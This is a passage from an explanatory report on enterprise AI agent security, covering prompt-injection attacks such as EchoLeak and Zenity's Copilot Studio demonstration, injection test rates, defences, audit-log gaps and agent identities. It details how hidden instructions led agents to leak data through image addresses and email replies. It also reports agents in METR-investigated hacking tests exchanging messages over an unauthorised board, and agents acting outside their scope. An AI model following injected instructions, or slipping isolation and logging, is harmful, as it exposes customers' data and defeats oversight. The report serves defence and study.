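3. Following the email, Copilot put confidential details into a web address in its answer. Microsoft had a filter to remove outside links, but the filter missed one of the formats for writing them.
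4. The address belonged to an image, and the employee's software loads images automatically. Requesting the image would deliver the details to whoever ran the server.
5. The software could load images only from approved addresses. One of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request, so the data left through Microsoft's own service.

The email also contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen a broken image at most. Aim Labs called the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open the email or follow a link. The attack still depended on the employee asking Copilot something that brought up the email in its search.

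Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and customers didn't need to do anything. Microsoft and Aim Labs made it public on 11 June. Microsoft said attackers had not accessed user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing "concrete data exfiltration" in a product in use. But the only theft they describe is Aim Labs' demonstration, and they report no attacks on real victims. Willison regarded EchoLeak as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products. The new feature seems to have been that it needed no click from the user.

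With EchoLeak, Copilot could leak data even though it couldn't send email by itself. This matters especially to cautious companies, which could reasonably have thought that an assistant that only reads and answers couldn't leak anything.

*When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) describes two similar ways that data could leak from other products in 2025. Slack automatically fetches a preview of any link posted in a channel, so an agent using Anthropic's Slack MCP server could leak data by posting a link that contained it. Anthropic archived the server instead of fixing it. In Salesforce's Agentforce, an attacker could submit instructions through a web form for sales enquiries. Salesforce's list of trusted destinations included an expired domain that was available for $5.

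Another Copilot flaw involving images emerged in June 2026. Varonis found that a link could make Copilot search the user's mail and put what it found into an image address. The user had to click the link but didn't have to type anything. Futurism reported that Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it.

### Zenity's copy of a customer service agent

In October 2024, Microsoft released a video about a customer service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built in Copilot Studio. *A Copilot Studio Story* (Sharbat, 2025) describes a simplified copy that Zenity built to attack. The copy monitored a mailbox that anyone could send email to and handled customers' requests without human involvement. When a request arrived, the agent looked up the right representative in a file, fetched the customer's details from Salesforce, and emailed everything to the representative.

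Zenity's researchers wrote to the mailbox as outsiders. Their first emails got the agent to send back the names of its data sources and tools. They used those names to make it send the whole file of representatives, and then a batch of Salesforce customer records. The replies went to the researchers' address within seconds.

In Zenity Labs' demonstration, the file had about ten rows, and the agent sent dozens of Salesforce records, as many as fitted in one email. *AgentFlayer* describes this as the theft of an entire customer database, which overstates what was taken, though an attacker could presumably have asked for more in further emails. The researchers attacked only their own copy of McKinsey's agent and reported no real victims.

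Zenity reported the flaw to Microsoft on 21 February 2025, and Microsoft issued a fix on 24 April. Microsoft rated it critical and paid Zenity $8,000. Zenity published the full attack in July. By then the emails it had used no longer worked, apparently because Microsoft had added or improved a filter for injected instructions. Zenity warned that other wordings would still get through. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* expressed wariness about security companies' reports in general but accepted this one because Microsoft had taken it seriously. In December 2025, Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* described another test agent on the same platform, which leaked credit card details and booked a trip for $0.

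Zenity advises builders to list the exact addresses that can trigger an agent. This would suit an agent that serves colleagues, but a customer service mailbox has to accept mail from strangers. Restricting outgoing mail would have been better for the agent in the demonstration. Its job was to write to the company's own representatives, so a rule against emailing anyone else would have blocked these replies without interfering with its work. The same rule would not work for Ruth's support agent, whose job is to answer strangers.

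### How often injections succeed

AI companies now publish injection test results for many of their models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, which are hidden in material the agent reads. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23%. These attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses in training. GPT-6 Sol, a related model, resisted 97.13%, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). Its failure rate was almost 14 times Astra's, so a company needs to know which model its agents run on.

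OpenAI also had its models tested by Gray Swan, a security company that collects successful attacks through public contests. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one such contest, for agents that handle emails, documents and code. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the US and UK governments' AI institutes took part in the work. To test Astra, Gray Swan used 1,810 selected attacks on coding, computer use and other tools, with up to 15 attempts per scenario.

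Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, are better still. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. The table also includes figures for an older model, Opus 4.5, from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, because they show how the attacks' success rate rises with repeated attempts.

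| Model in Gray Swan's tests | Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 8.5% |

The companies may have used different attacks and safeguards, so the table is better for tracking each company's progress than for comparing companies. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, whose system card has a section on prompt injection (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

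It is harder to judge how well Google's models resist these attacks. Its card for Gemini 3 gave no absolute success rates, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach* test, built around office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, is the only known one to succeed against Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells AI security services, so it has a reason to advertise this. If the claim is true, Gemini 4 Carbon withstood the other known tests but failed a new kind.

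How often these attacks succeed also depends on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat compared two settings for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

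For email, Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Email (n=50)* lists attack success rates from May 2026, ranging from 2% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 20% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. With only 50 cases, 2% is a single successful attack. Newer models have since replaced both.

### Why a low rate can still matter

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker can easily make 100 attempts because an email costs almost nothing to send. At Astra's failure rate of 0.21% on OpenAI's own test, the same calculation gives about 19% after 100 attempts and 88% after 1,000.

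Real attempts aren't independent, though. If they were, Opus 4.5's 4.7% failure rate per attempt would produce at least one failure in 38% of cases after 10 attempts and in 99% after 100. The measured figures were 33.6% and 63%. This is probably because the published rates are averages over many scenarios. Nearly all attacks probably fail in some scenarios, while in others they succeed easily. A company running a single agent can't tell from the average which kind it has.

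The tests also differ from ordinary business in ways that could make them overstate or understate the risk. Gray Swan selected its attacks, while hardly any of the mail in Ruth's support mailbox will be an attack. As TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions, such percentages don't give the probability of a breach. But an attacker can learn from each reply, as Zenity did when it used the names of the agent's tools to write its next email.

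One success in 1,000 attempts might be tolerable if it exposed one parcel's delivery date, but not if it exposed all 20,000 customers' addresses.

### Training models and filtering what they read

Training has helped. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, searches for injections that work, and OpenAI trains its models to resist them while still finishing legitimate tasks. OpenAI's internal test also uses GPT-Red, so Gray Swan's result is probably better evidence that the resistance carries over to unfamiliar attacks. Gray Swan's result fell by about two-thirds, from 27.0% to 8.5%, which is a large improvement but not immunity. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

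Filters are meant to catch malicious text before the model reads it. They are inexpensive, require no change to the agent, and can block known attacks. But EchoLeak's email passed Microsoft's filter because it resembled normal correspondence, and there are too many ways to phrase an instruction for a filter to recognise them all. A stricter filter would also block messages from genuine customers, some of whom write things like "please ignore my last message".

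Both defences make attacks succeed less often, but neither limits what a successful attack can do. In CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*, Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury says agent hijacking can be managed but not fixed. Zenity sells tools for managing it, but the test results so far are consistent with his view.

### Separating what an agent reads from what it can do

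Reddy and Gujral recommend strictly separating trusted from untrusted text. One version puts markers around outside text and tells the model never to follow instructions between them. This is easy to add, but it relies on the model to ignore those instructions. A stricter version keeps outsiders' emails separate from internal documents. This would have prevented Copilot from combining the two in one answer, but it would also have made Copilot miss some emails that employees wanted it to use.

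Ruth's support agent could go further, because its task hardly varies. One model, with no access to the order system, could read the customer's email and output only an order number and a request chosen from a short list, such as "where is my parcel?". Ordinary software would then check that the order belonged to the sender, look it up and fill in a standard reply. A malicious email could still make the model choose the wrong request, but it couldn't get the agent to send the customer list.

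This design makes the agent less flexible. A customer with two problems, or an unusual one, would get a clumsy answer or have to wait for a person. The same design wouldn't work for Ruth's file agent, because its users can ask about anything and the agent has to read the documents to answer.

### Checking who will see the output

To stop agents from revealing too much in shared channels, as the chief financial officer's agent does in South's example, Kolhe proposes having the company's software check which material all the recipients are allowed to read. It would do this before the agent retrieves anything, then give the agent a token for only that material. In a channel with just Ruth and Owen, the file agent could use only the 500 files that both of them can open. It would never fetch Ruth's notes on staff performance, so no hidden instruction could get it to reveal them there.

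This approach is safer than scanning finished answers for sensitive data, because a scanner must recognise the data in whatever form the agent presents it. The approach requires accurate permissions in every connected system, and one new member with little access would reduce what the agent could tell everyone else in the channel. Kolhe leads product strategy for AI agents at Okta, which sells software for this kind of access control.

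Kolhe presents EchoLeak as an example of the same failure, but checking the audience in this way wouldn't have stopped it. Copilot's answer was meant only for an employee who was entitled to see everything in it. The data leaked because the employee's software contacted an outside server to load an image. Preventing that requires controlling where data can go as well as who can read it, for example by not loading outside images in an agent's answers. *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks* (Lang, 2026) describes a milder measure, in which ChatGPT shows users what data it is about to send and asks them to confirm.

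### What human approval stops and what it misses

OpenAI's workspace agents ask for approval by default before write actions such as sending an email. A similar default would probably have stopped Zenity's attack, because a representative asked to approve an email sending dozens of customer records to a stranger would have had good reason to refuse.

The default doesn't cover reading, so it helps only if the data then leaves through a write action. In EchoLeak, the data left through Copilot's answer to a question, which isn't a write action. The default also wouldn't stop a leak from a workspace agent whose answer could load an outside image.

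Builders can also relax the default, as Ruth did for replies. As a partial substitute for approval, OpenAI lets administrators and builders limit the values an agent may use in an action, such as the recipients of an email. These limits apply even when nobody approves the action.

OpenAI's tests of a related safeguard suggest that approval prevents unauthorised transactions better than data leaks. The tests placed agents in realistic office software, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and gave them a policy on when to stop and ask the user. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy cut unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, but data leaks only from 14.1% to 8.8%. For Astra, transactions fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, while leaks barely changed, from 4.3% to 4.5%. A payment is an obvious moment to ask, but an agent may not recognise that it is disclosing anything. The policy also relies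 on the model to decide when to ask, which is risky if an email has already misled it. A rule requiring approval for every write action doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

Approval depends on how carefully the person giving it reads. If Ruth's staff had 200 replies to approve each day, spending 30 seconds on each would take 100 minutes. Spending five seconds on each would take about 17 minutes, but they would hardly be reading the replies. They also need to see the actual recipient and the full text, because a summary written by a misled model could leave out the harmful part. Rather than have staff approve every reply, the company could have ordinary software send the routine ones and hold unusual ones for approval, such as any reply containing an address that doesn't match the customer's order. Staff might then have only five replies a day to approve, and could read them properly.

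## Why do some agents, and some of what they do, escape notice?

If the support agent emailed a hundred customers' addresses to a stranger, the bicycle company might never find out. Its security staff might not know that Ruth had built an agent, or they might know about it but have no record of what it did. They might also have a full record in which the leak looked like any other reply. These problems need separate remedies, because finding every agent doesn't help much if the logs have gaps, and even complete logs don't help if nobody can tell a leak from routine work.

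### Agents that nobody knows about

A hidden agent is one that the security team doesn't know about or can't see. Many probably start innocently. Microsoft describes a member of a support team who builds a help desk agent, connects it to a company database, and decides that users don't need to sign in. Security teams rarely get a signal when this happens, and in Microsoft's example there is no alert or review.

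Employees now build agents inside the project trackers, sales databases and automation tools they already use. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) reports an analysis of data from customers' systems by Nudge Security, which sells software for finding AI tools and their connections. Among organisations with at least one agent, the median had seven and about 44% had more than ten. The agents ran on 15 platforms, and more than half of these organisations had them on at least two. Security staff who check only ChatGPT and Copilot Studio could therefore miss an agent that a sales manager built in Zapier.

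Employees also connect personal agents to their work accounts. The Hacker News' *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026) lists several ways to do this, and they leave different traces. If the employee clicks "Allow" on a consent screen, as someone at Vercel apparently did, an administrator can normally find the grant and revoke it. If the employee saves a password in the agent's own browser, the agent's login looks like the employee's. An agent may also use an API key the employee created, or it may run on the employee's laptop, as the open-source agent OpenClaw can, with access to whatever the laptop can reach.

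Microsoft's tighter consent rules affect only the consent screen. An employee who is refused there might give the agent a password instead, which would be harder to spot and would probably give the agent more access. An article in The Hacker News recommends allowing personal agents under supervision rather than trying to block them. It reads like a sales pitch in places, but the risk of employees sharing passwords is a fair argument for its advice.

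Other agents drop out of sight because people stop using them. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Arrakis examined thousands of agents in its customers' production systems over 12 weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days, and 44% had not run for 180 days. An outsider who knew the right addresses could start about a quarter of the agents idle for 60 days through unsigned webhooks, which are web addresses that accept requests without verifying who sent them. Their stored credentials would still work.

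Some of these agents were still in use but between runs. An agent that helps with quarterly accounts, for example, can go nearly 90 days without running. The 180-day figure is therefore a better guide to how many agents people have abandoned, although it could include a few that run once a year.

Dormant agents tend to stay because nobody is responsible for removing them. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey commissioned by Zenity, only 15% of respondents said more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner, according to Business Wire. In another survey by the alliance, reported by The Paypers, 82% of enterprises had unknown agents in their systems and only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents.

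A company may also know about two agents but not about the link between them, as with Copilot Studio's Connected Agents. Agents can also create such links themselves. Pogorelec describes an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, into hacking tests that OpenAI ran on about 1,200 agents. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they communicated through an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Because these were tests of hacking ability, the result is weak evidence of how often office agents would do the same.

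An inventory can help a company find agents it has overlooked. Microsoft's Power Platform Inventory lists a company's Copilot Studio agents with their owners and recent use, which makes dormant and ownerless agents fairly easy to find. But it doesn't list agents on other vendors' platforms, so a company with agents on five platforms may need five inventories or a product that combines them.

Many large companies don't have such a combined list. Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm, surveyed 202 IT and security decision-makers for Cequence Security, which sells software for controlling agents. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control*, 53% had an automated, central inventory, 18% kept one by hand, and 28% had only partial visibility. In *Agents Without Guardrails*, Cequence's marketing chief, Dasher (2026), writes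 that 47% "cannot reliably inventory all deployed agents". That figure includes everyone with a manual list, although a company with a dozen agents could keep a reliable one in a spreadsheet. TechInformed more accurately describes the 47% as lacking an automated, centralised inventory.

### Actions that never reach the log

Even when a company knows about an agent, it relies on the platform to record what people change and what the agent does. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that some changes to an agent's settings left no entry in Microsoft 365's audit log. Datadog's researchers noticed the missing entries while working on CoPhish.

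Microsoft publishes a list of the administrative events that Copilot Studio records, and the researchers tested the log against it. They created an agent, changed its settings, shared it and published it. After 30 minutes, the log contained only two kinds of Copilot Studio event, one of them the agent's creation. They waited 24 hours for late entries, but none arrived, leaving four kinds of documented event missing from the log.

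| Change with no log entry | What someone with editing rights could have done unrecorded |
|---|---|
| Sign-in settings | Opened the agent to anonymous visitors |
| Settings for Application Insights, which can record conversations | Turned off that record |
| Sharing | Given other employees access to the agent |
| Publishing | Put an altered version into use |

The gaps are more serious when combined. Suppose Ruth's file agent ran on her account and a colleague had permission to edit it. He could have removed the sign-in requirement, turned off the conversation record, published the changes and then questioned the agent anonymously about supplier contracts. Copilot Studio's audit log would have missed the changes. It would also have missed the conversation, because it records conversations only when the user has signed in. The file store might still have logged the reads, but under Ruth's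 name. Datadog tested only the missing log entries, and did not report that anyone had used them to hide an attack.

Datadog reported the gaps on 2 September 2025. Microsoft rated them "important" and had fixed them by 5 October. Datadog confirmed that all four events were appearing, but in November the entries for sign-in settings and Application Insights were missing again. Microsoft planned another fix for mid-January 2026, after which one of the two appeared some of the time. In March, Microsoft said its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem, but Datadog said it was continuing.

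Different event labels may partly explain the disagreement. Microsoft's documentation now lists the Application Insights event under a shorter label than the one in Datadog's searches. If Microsoft renamed the event, a search for the exact old label would miss it, so a company that has copied Datadog's searches should probably look for both labels. A name change wouldn't explain the missing sign-in event, which has the same label in both places.

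Microsoft's documentation also describes some intentional limits. Copilot Studio doesn't log conversations in certain channels, and it records activity only for users with a Microsoft 365 licence. The audit entry for a conversation includes an identifier for the transcript but not the text, which Microsoft stores separately. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* defends leaving the text out, because anyone who took over an administrator's account could otherwise search the log for confidential information. That is a good reason, but it means investigators have to get the transcript elsewhere to see what a user asked for.

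Microsoft charges by volume for audit records of AI applications from other vendors, and the customer has to turn the feature on first. It keeps those records for 180 days, so a company that discovers a leak seven months later may have lost the entries it needs.

### Copilot's missing file names

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that EchoLeak targeted, also had a logging gap. When it summarises a file for an employee, the audit log is supposed to include an entry identifying the file. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio found that Copilot sometimes returned a file's contents without that entry being logged. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that a user could cause this deliberately by rephrasing the request. It could also happen by accident, which is how Korman found it.

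The flaw didn't give anyone new access, but it could have let an employee about to join a competitor go through the customer files without leaving the evidence the company would later look for.

Pistachio describes the log as empty in such cases. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a narrower fault, where the log recorded the conversation but not the file's name. In that case, an investigator could have seen that the employee used Copilot at 4.15 p.m. but not which file it summarised. When the site tried a similar request after Microsoft's fix, the record listed the files Copilot had consulted.

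Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and completed the fix in August 2025. It did not issue a public catalogue entry for the flaw, and it told Korman it had no plans to notify customers, because the fix reached them automatically. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury of Zenity had disclosed the same problem a year earlier.

Microsoft's reasoning works for a flaw whose effects end once the software is fixed, but this fix didn't restore the missing file names to old records. A company investigating a leak from the first half of 2025 could wrongly clear an employee because the log listed no files. To avoid that mistake, the company would need to know about the flaw, even though it had no update to install.

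### Why a complete record can look normal

Suppose security staff know about the support agent and every log works, but a stranger's email tricks the agent into sending out a hundred customers' addresses. The company has four common kinds of monitoring, and each covers a different part of the incident.

Sign-in alerts can flag unusual ways of getting into an account, such as a login from a strange country or without multi-factor authentication. In Splunk's example, a sign-in record shows that a user passed multi-factor authentication but opened Copilot from a device the company didn't manage, which is worth following up. The support agent doesn't log in each time an email arrives, and when the platform renews its token, the renewal looks the same whether the emails are honest or malicious. If the agent uses Ruth's account, the sign-in service also has no separate account to monitor.

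Device monitoring tracks the programs, files and network connections on company laptops and servers, and is good at catching programs that steal passwords. The support agent runs on the platform's servers, where the company has no monitoring software, so nothing unusual happens on the monitored devices. Device monitoring has a better chance of catching a personal agent on a laptop, but it still has to distinguish the agent's work from the employee's.

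Data-loss prevention scans outgoing data for sensitive material, such as card numbers or lists of addresses, but only on the routes it covers. Markovic points out that when an employee connects an AI tool through OAuth, data can travel directly between two cloud services without crossing the company's network. Arrakis found that 70% of agents had at least one connection it classed as sensitive, and that 99.4% of those agents had no verified data-loss prevention on that connection. Some may have had protection that Arrakis couldn't confirm.

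Ruth's agent sends its reply through the company's mail server, so data-loss prevention there has a good chance of stopping a message that contains a hundred addresses. It is less likely to stop a message with one address, because the agent's replies often contain one. An attacker who sent a hundred emails, each asking for one address, might get the same data without triggering the rule.

Central log analysis collects records from many systems and searches them for suspicious patterns. It could combine the order system's log with the mail server's, and none of the other systems does this. But here those records show only the agent's routine work. Dasher, who is promoting a product that monitors agents' behaviour, gives the example of a support agent that is allowed to issue a refund and issues hundreds.

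Central log analysis can be more useful for detecting the use of a stolen token than for detecting an agent that a malicious email has misdirected. The Drift intruder's requests came from unfamiliar network addresses, which a search could pick out. A misdirected agent's requests come from the usual platform and account, at the usual times.

### What an alert would need to know

An alert can distinguish the leak from ordinary work only if the record links each action to its reason. The table shows seven useful fields, filled in for the leak of a hundred orders.

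| Field | Entry for the leak | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| User | The stranger who sent the email | Identifies whom the agent was serving |
| Agent | Support agent | Separates its actions from Ruth's |
| Task | Reply to one email | Groups everything the agent did because of that email |
| Caller | Mailbox trigger | Shows whether a person, an event or another agent started the run |
| Tool | Order lookup | Identifies the function the agent used |
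| Resource | Orders 4318 to 4417 | Shows whose data the agent read |
| Result | 100 records returned | Separates a successful read from a refused one |

The task field makes the biggest difference here because it links each lookup to the email that prompted it. A hundred lookups in a morning are normal for an agent that answers 300 emails a day, but a hundred for one email would be very strange, since a reply normally needs only one. The company could set an alert for any task that involves more than, say, three orders.

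That rule would miss an attacker who sends a hundred separate emails. To catch this attacker, the alert would have to compare the user with the customer who placed each order. But a company that can make that comparison would do better to have the order system refuse the lookup when the two don't match, since an alert arrives only after the agent has read the record.

Arrakis found agents that could pass a task to a second agent, which ran under its own credentials. The first agent then receives data it has no permission to read, and the log of the system holding the data may record only the second agent. An investigator would need the caller field to trace the request back to the first agent.

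According to Microsoft, Copilot's records include fields for the user, the agent, the plugins involved, each file or message that Copilot accessed, the type of access, and whether it succeeded. Another field marks material in which Microsoft detected a prompt injection, though an injection that the detector misses presumably goes unmarked. The common fields don't include the task or any other agent that called the one recorded. Investigators may be able to work out the task from the transcript, but an automatic alert can't easily do that.

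Besides the events that help investigators match a run to the file store's entries, OpenAI's compliance tools provide each agent's full configuration, a log of every change to it, and a trace of every run. A trace should let investigators group actions by task. A company whose agents are spread across several platforms would still have to convert these records to one format, and some of the other platforms may not offer traces.

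### How far an agent can get before the log catches up

Even a good record can arrive late. In a document current as of 29 April 2026, OpenAI says 99% of events reach its compliance log in under 30 minutes. It publishes the log in files that each cover about ten minutes.

Suppose a misdirected agent makes one call every two seconds. If an event took 30 minutes to appear in the log, the agent could make 900 more calls in that time. Most events should appear sooner, and a ten-minute delay would allow 300 more calls. One event in a hundred may take longer than half an hour.

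The harm depends on how much data each call returns. If each call returned one order, 900 calls would expose at most 900 of the bicycle company's 20,000 customers. If each call returned 100 customers' records, the agent could read all 20,000 in 200 calls, which would take less than seven minutes. Limiting the size of each response could therefore matter more than shortening the delay.

After an action is logged, the company's software still has to collect the log file and apply its rules, and then somebody has to read the alert and stop the agent. In EMA's survey, 32% of respondents said they could automatically detect and contain an agent's out-of-scope action within minutes, while about 55% said it would take hours and manual steps. An agent working at the same pace would make 3,600 calls in two hours.

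This delay applies to one logging route. The order system's own log might record the same calls within seconds, and the company could base its alert on that log instead. Other routes may be slower. Datadog allowed 24 hours for entries to reach Microsoft's audit log before treating them as missing, though many presumably arrive much earlier.

Preventive controls work without the log. The mail server can reject a message to an unapproved address, or the platform can hold the message until a person approves it. Logs are a poor way to stop an agent that can finish the damage in seven minutes, but they are still necessary for finding out what an agent read before a control stopped it. OpenAI's logs should be good evidence because nobody can alter the files afterwards.

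### What the surveys measured

Several companies published figures in 2026 on how well organisations can see their agents. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) covers a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Illumio, a security company, probably sponsored the survey, and its executive comments on the results. *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a report on cloud software development from another security company, Palo Alto Networks.

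| Study | Sponsor | Based on | Finding about visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudge Security | Itself | Data from customers' systems | Median of seven agents, among organisations that had any |
| Arrakis | Itself | Thousands of agents in customers' systems | 76% had not run for 60 days |
| EMA | Cequence | Answers from 202 decision-makers | 46% couldn't "easily and completely" produce a record of one agent's actions over 30 days |
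| Survey covered by Zorz | Probably Illumio | Answers from 1,100 decision-makers | 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes |
| Palo Alto Networks | Itself | Organisations' answers | 40% had been unable to reconstruct an agent's actions |

These results depend heavily on how the questions are worded. In the survey that Zorz covers, 84% of respondents said they had visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action. The bicycle company could truthfully say both that it has visibility, because the file store logs every read, and that it can't audit every action, because the log names Ruth.

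In each of the bottom three findings, which come from different questions, between 40% and 51% of respondents reported some difficulty in reconstructing what an agent did. This is reasonable evidence that the problem is common, but weaker evidence of how serious it is, since a company that needs two days to assemble a complete record would count among EMA's 46%.

Palo Alto Networks also reported a likely cause, which is that 53% of engineers in software development log agents' actions under their own identities or personal access tokens. Investigators then face the same problem as with Owen's overwritten price list. The figure may not apply to sales or support staff.

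EMA's most quoted figure is that 65% of respondents had seen an agent act outside its intended scope or authorised access. This combines the 29% who reported a measurable effect on the organisation with the 36% who reported a near miss. According to TechInformed, the "measurable" answer covered data exposure as well as financial, operational and reputational consequences, and EMA's report doesn't separate them by type or severity. The 65% could therefore include both respondents whose agent opened the wrong folder and respondents whose agent leaked a customer database.

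The 65% figure also provides very little evidence about a company the size of Ruth's, because all the respondents worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Those organisations were all using or evaluating agents, and 71% had their headquarters in North America. Even if EMA had chosen the 202 respondents at random, the figure would have a margin of error of about seven points either way.

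Some of the publicity misstates what respondents said. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* says that companies have paused, discontinued or abandoned 31% of agent pilots, and that many left working credentials behind. But according to TechInformed, EMA asked what had happened to *most* of the pilots that didn't reach production. 19% of respondents said their organisations had paused them indefinitely, and 12% said they had discontinued or abandoned them. The 31% is therefore a share of respondents, and the share of pilots could be much higher or lower.

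Self-reported figures are especially weak here because people can't report an agent they don't know about or an action that nobody recorded. Just over a third of EMA's respondents reported no *known* out-of-scope action. Some of them may have agents that stayed in scope and others may have poor logs, but the survey results don't show which. A company that improved its monitoring might move from "none known" to "near miss" without its agents behaving any worse. Confidence is also a poor substitute for records. In the same survey, 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents didn't have more access than they needed, but only 33% said they gave new agents just the access required for the task.

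The data from Nudge and Arrakis avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on people's memories or guesses. But it covers only organisations that bought their products, which may have more agents than most or worry more about them. It also includes only what those products can detect, and an exposed agent hasn't necessarily been attacked.

Direct tests are more reliable than surveys. Datadog found the missing Copilot Studio events by changing an agent's settings and then looking for the log entries. Any customer could do the same with a test agent, given an afternoon's work and a day's wait. A manager who hadn't tried it could have answered a survey in good faith that the company logged every change to its agents.

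## Does giving each agent its own identity solve the problem?

A company can stop its logs from naming the wrong person by giving each agent its own account in the company's directory, called an agent identity. The IT department could then set the file agent's permissions separately from Ruth's, and an administrator could disable the agent while she carried on working. A shared API key allows neither, because several agents use the same key and cancelling it stops them all.

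An ordinary service account already provides much of this. Microsoft's agent identities add a label that marks the account as an agent's, and a sponsor, the employee responsible for it. According to Semperis, which sells security software for company directories, an agent can also receive its access as a package that expires after a period set by an administrator. The sponsor may request an extension. A forgotten agent would therefore lose its access even if it was still running, whereas a refresh token keeps renewing as long as the agent uses it.

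Companies already have more software accounts than they can manage by hand. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million software accounts that found 144 for every human account. Microsoft therefore lets companies create agent identities from a template, and most of the new risks come from that template.

### How Microsoft Entra Agent ID works

Entra is Microsoft's directory and sign-in service, and each organisation has its own directory in it, called a tenant. Entra Agent ID, which Copilot Studio already uses, extends the service to agents. Datadog Security Labs' three-article series *Entra Agent ID* (2026) explains the extension's four main parts.

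| Part | What it does | At the bicycle company |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | Serves as the template for a kind of agent and holds the credentials | "Customer service agents" |
| Blueprint principal | Represents the blueprint in one tenant and creates agent identities there | One, in the company's tenant |
| Agent identity | Serves as the account of an individual agent | One for the support agent, one for a returns agent |
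| Agent user | Gives an agent identity an optional user account, which can have a mailbox or join Teams channels | One for the support agent |

The agent user would solve a problem Ruth had from the start, because the support agent could have its own mailbox and wouldn't need to use hers.

An agent identity has no password or key. According to Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* (2026), "the Blueprint impersonates them". When the support agent needs to look up an order, the process is roughly this:

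1. The agent's software presents the blueprint's credential to Entra and names the support agent.
2. Entra returns a token that is good only for exchange.
3. The software exchanges it for an access token in the support agent's name, with the support agent's permissions.
4. The order system checks that token and records the support agent as the caller.

If a person is involved, the agent can instead act on that person's behalf, with a token that limits it to what the person is allowed to do.

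Keeping credentials on the blueprint prevents an attacker who gains control of one agent's account from attaching a new password to it and coming back later. It also leaves the company with fewer secrets to store and replace.

An administrator can grant permissions directly to one agent identity, or the agent can inherit them from the blueprint principal. An agent can inherit a permission only if the blueprint lists it as inheritable and somebody has granted it to the blueprint principal. All the blueprint's agents then receive it, including any created later. Datadog's June article described inheritance only for delegated permissions, but Semperis reports that it now also covers permissions an agent uses with no person involved.

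Inherited permissions are easy to overlook. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) found that they didn't appear on the agent identity, so a reviewer had to examine the blueprint and its principal as well. Semperis found them in the preview version of Microsoft's programming interface but not in the stable version. A company whose audit tool uses the stable version could conclude that an agent had no access to the staff directory when it could read all of it.

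### Which powers Microsoft withholds

Microsoft doesn't allow agent identities to hold the most powerful administrative roles, such as User Administrator or Global Administrator, which controls the whole tenant. It also blocks some individual permissions, such as reading all of a company's Teams chats without a user present.

Compass, a security testing company, tried to assign 1,041 permissions to an agent identity. Microsoft blocked 97 and allowed 944. Compass considers six of the allowed permissions dangerous enough to put a whole tenant at risk, though many of the others may be harmless. For example, Microsoft blocked a permission that lets an agent create and change any application, but allowed a narrower one that still lets it add credentials to existing applications. An attacker who can do that can act as those applications.

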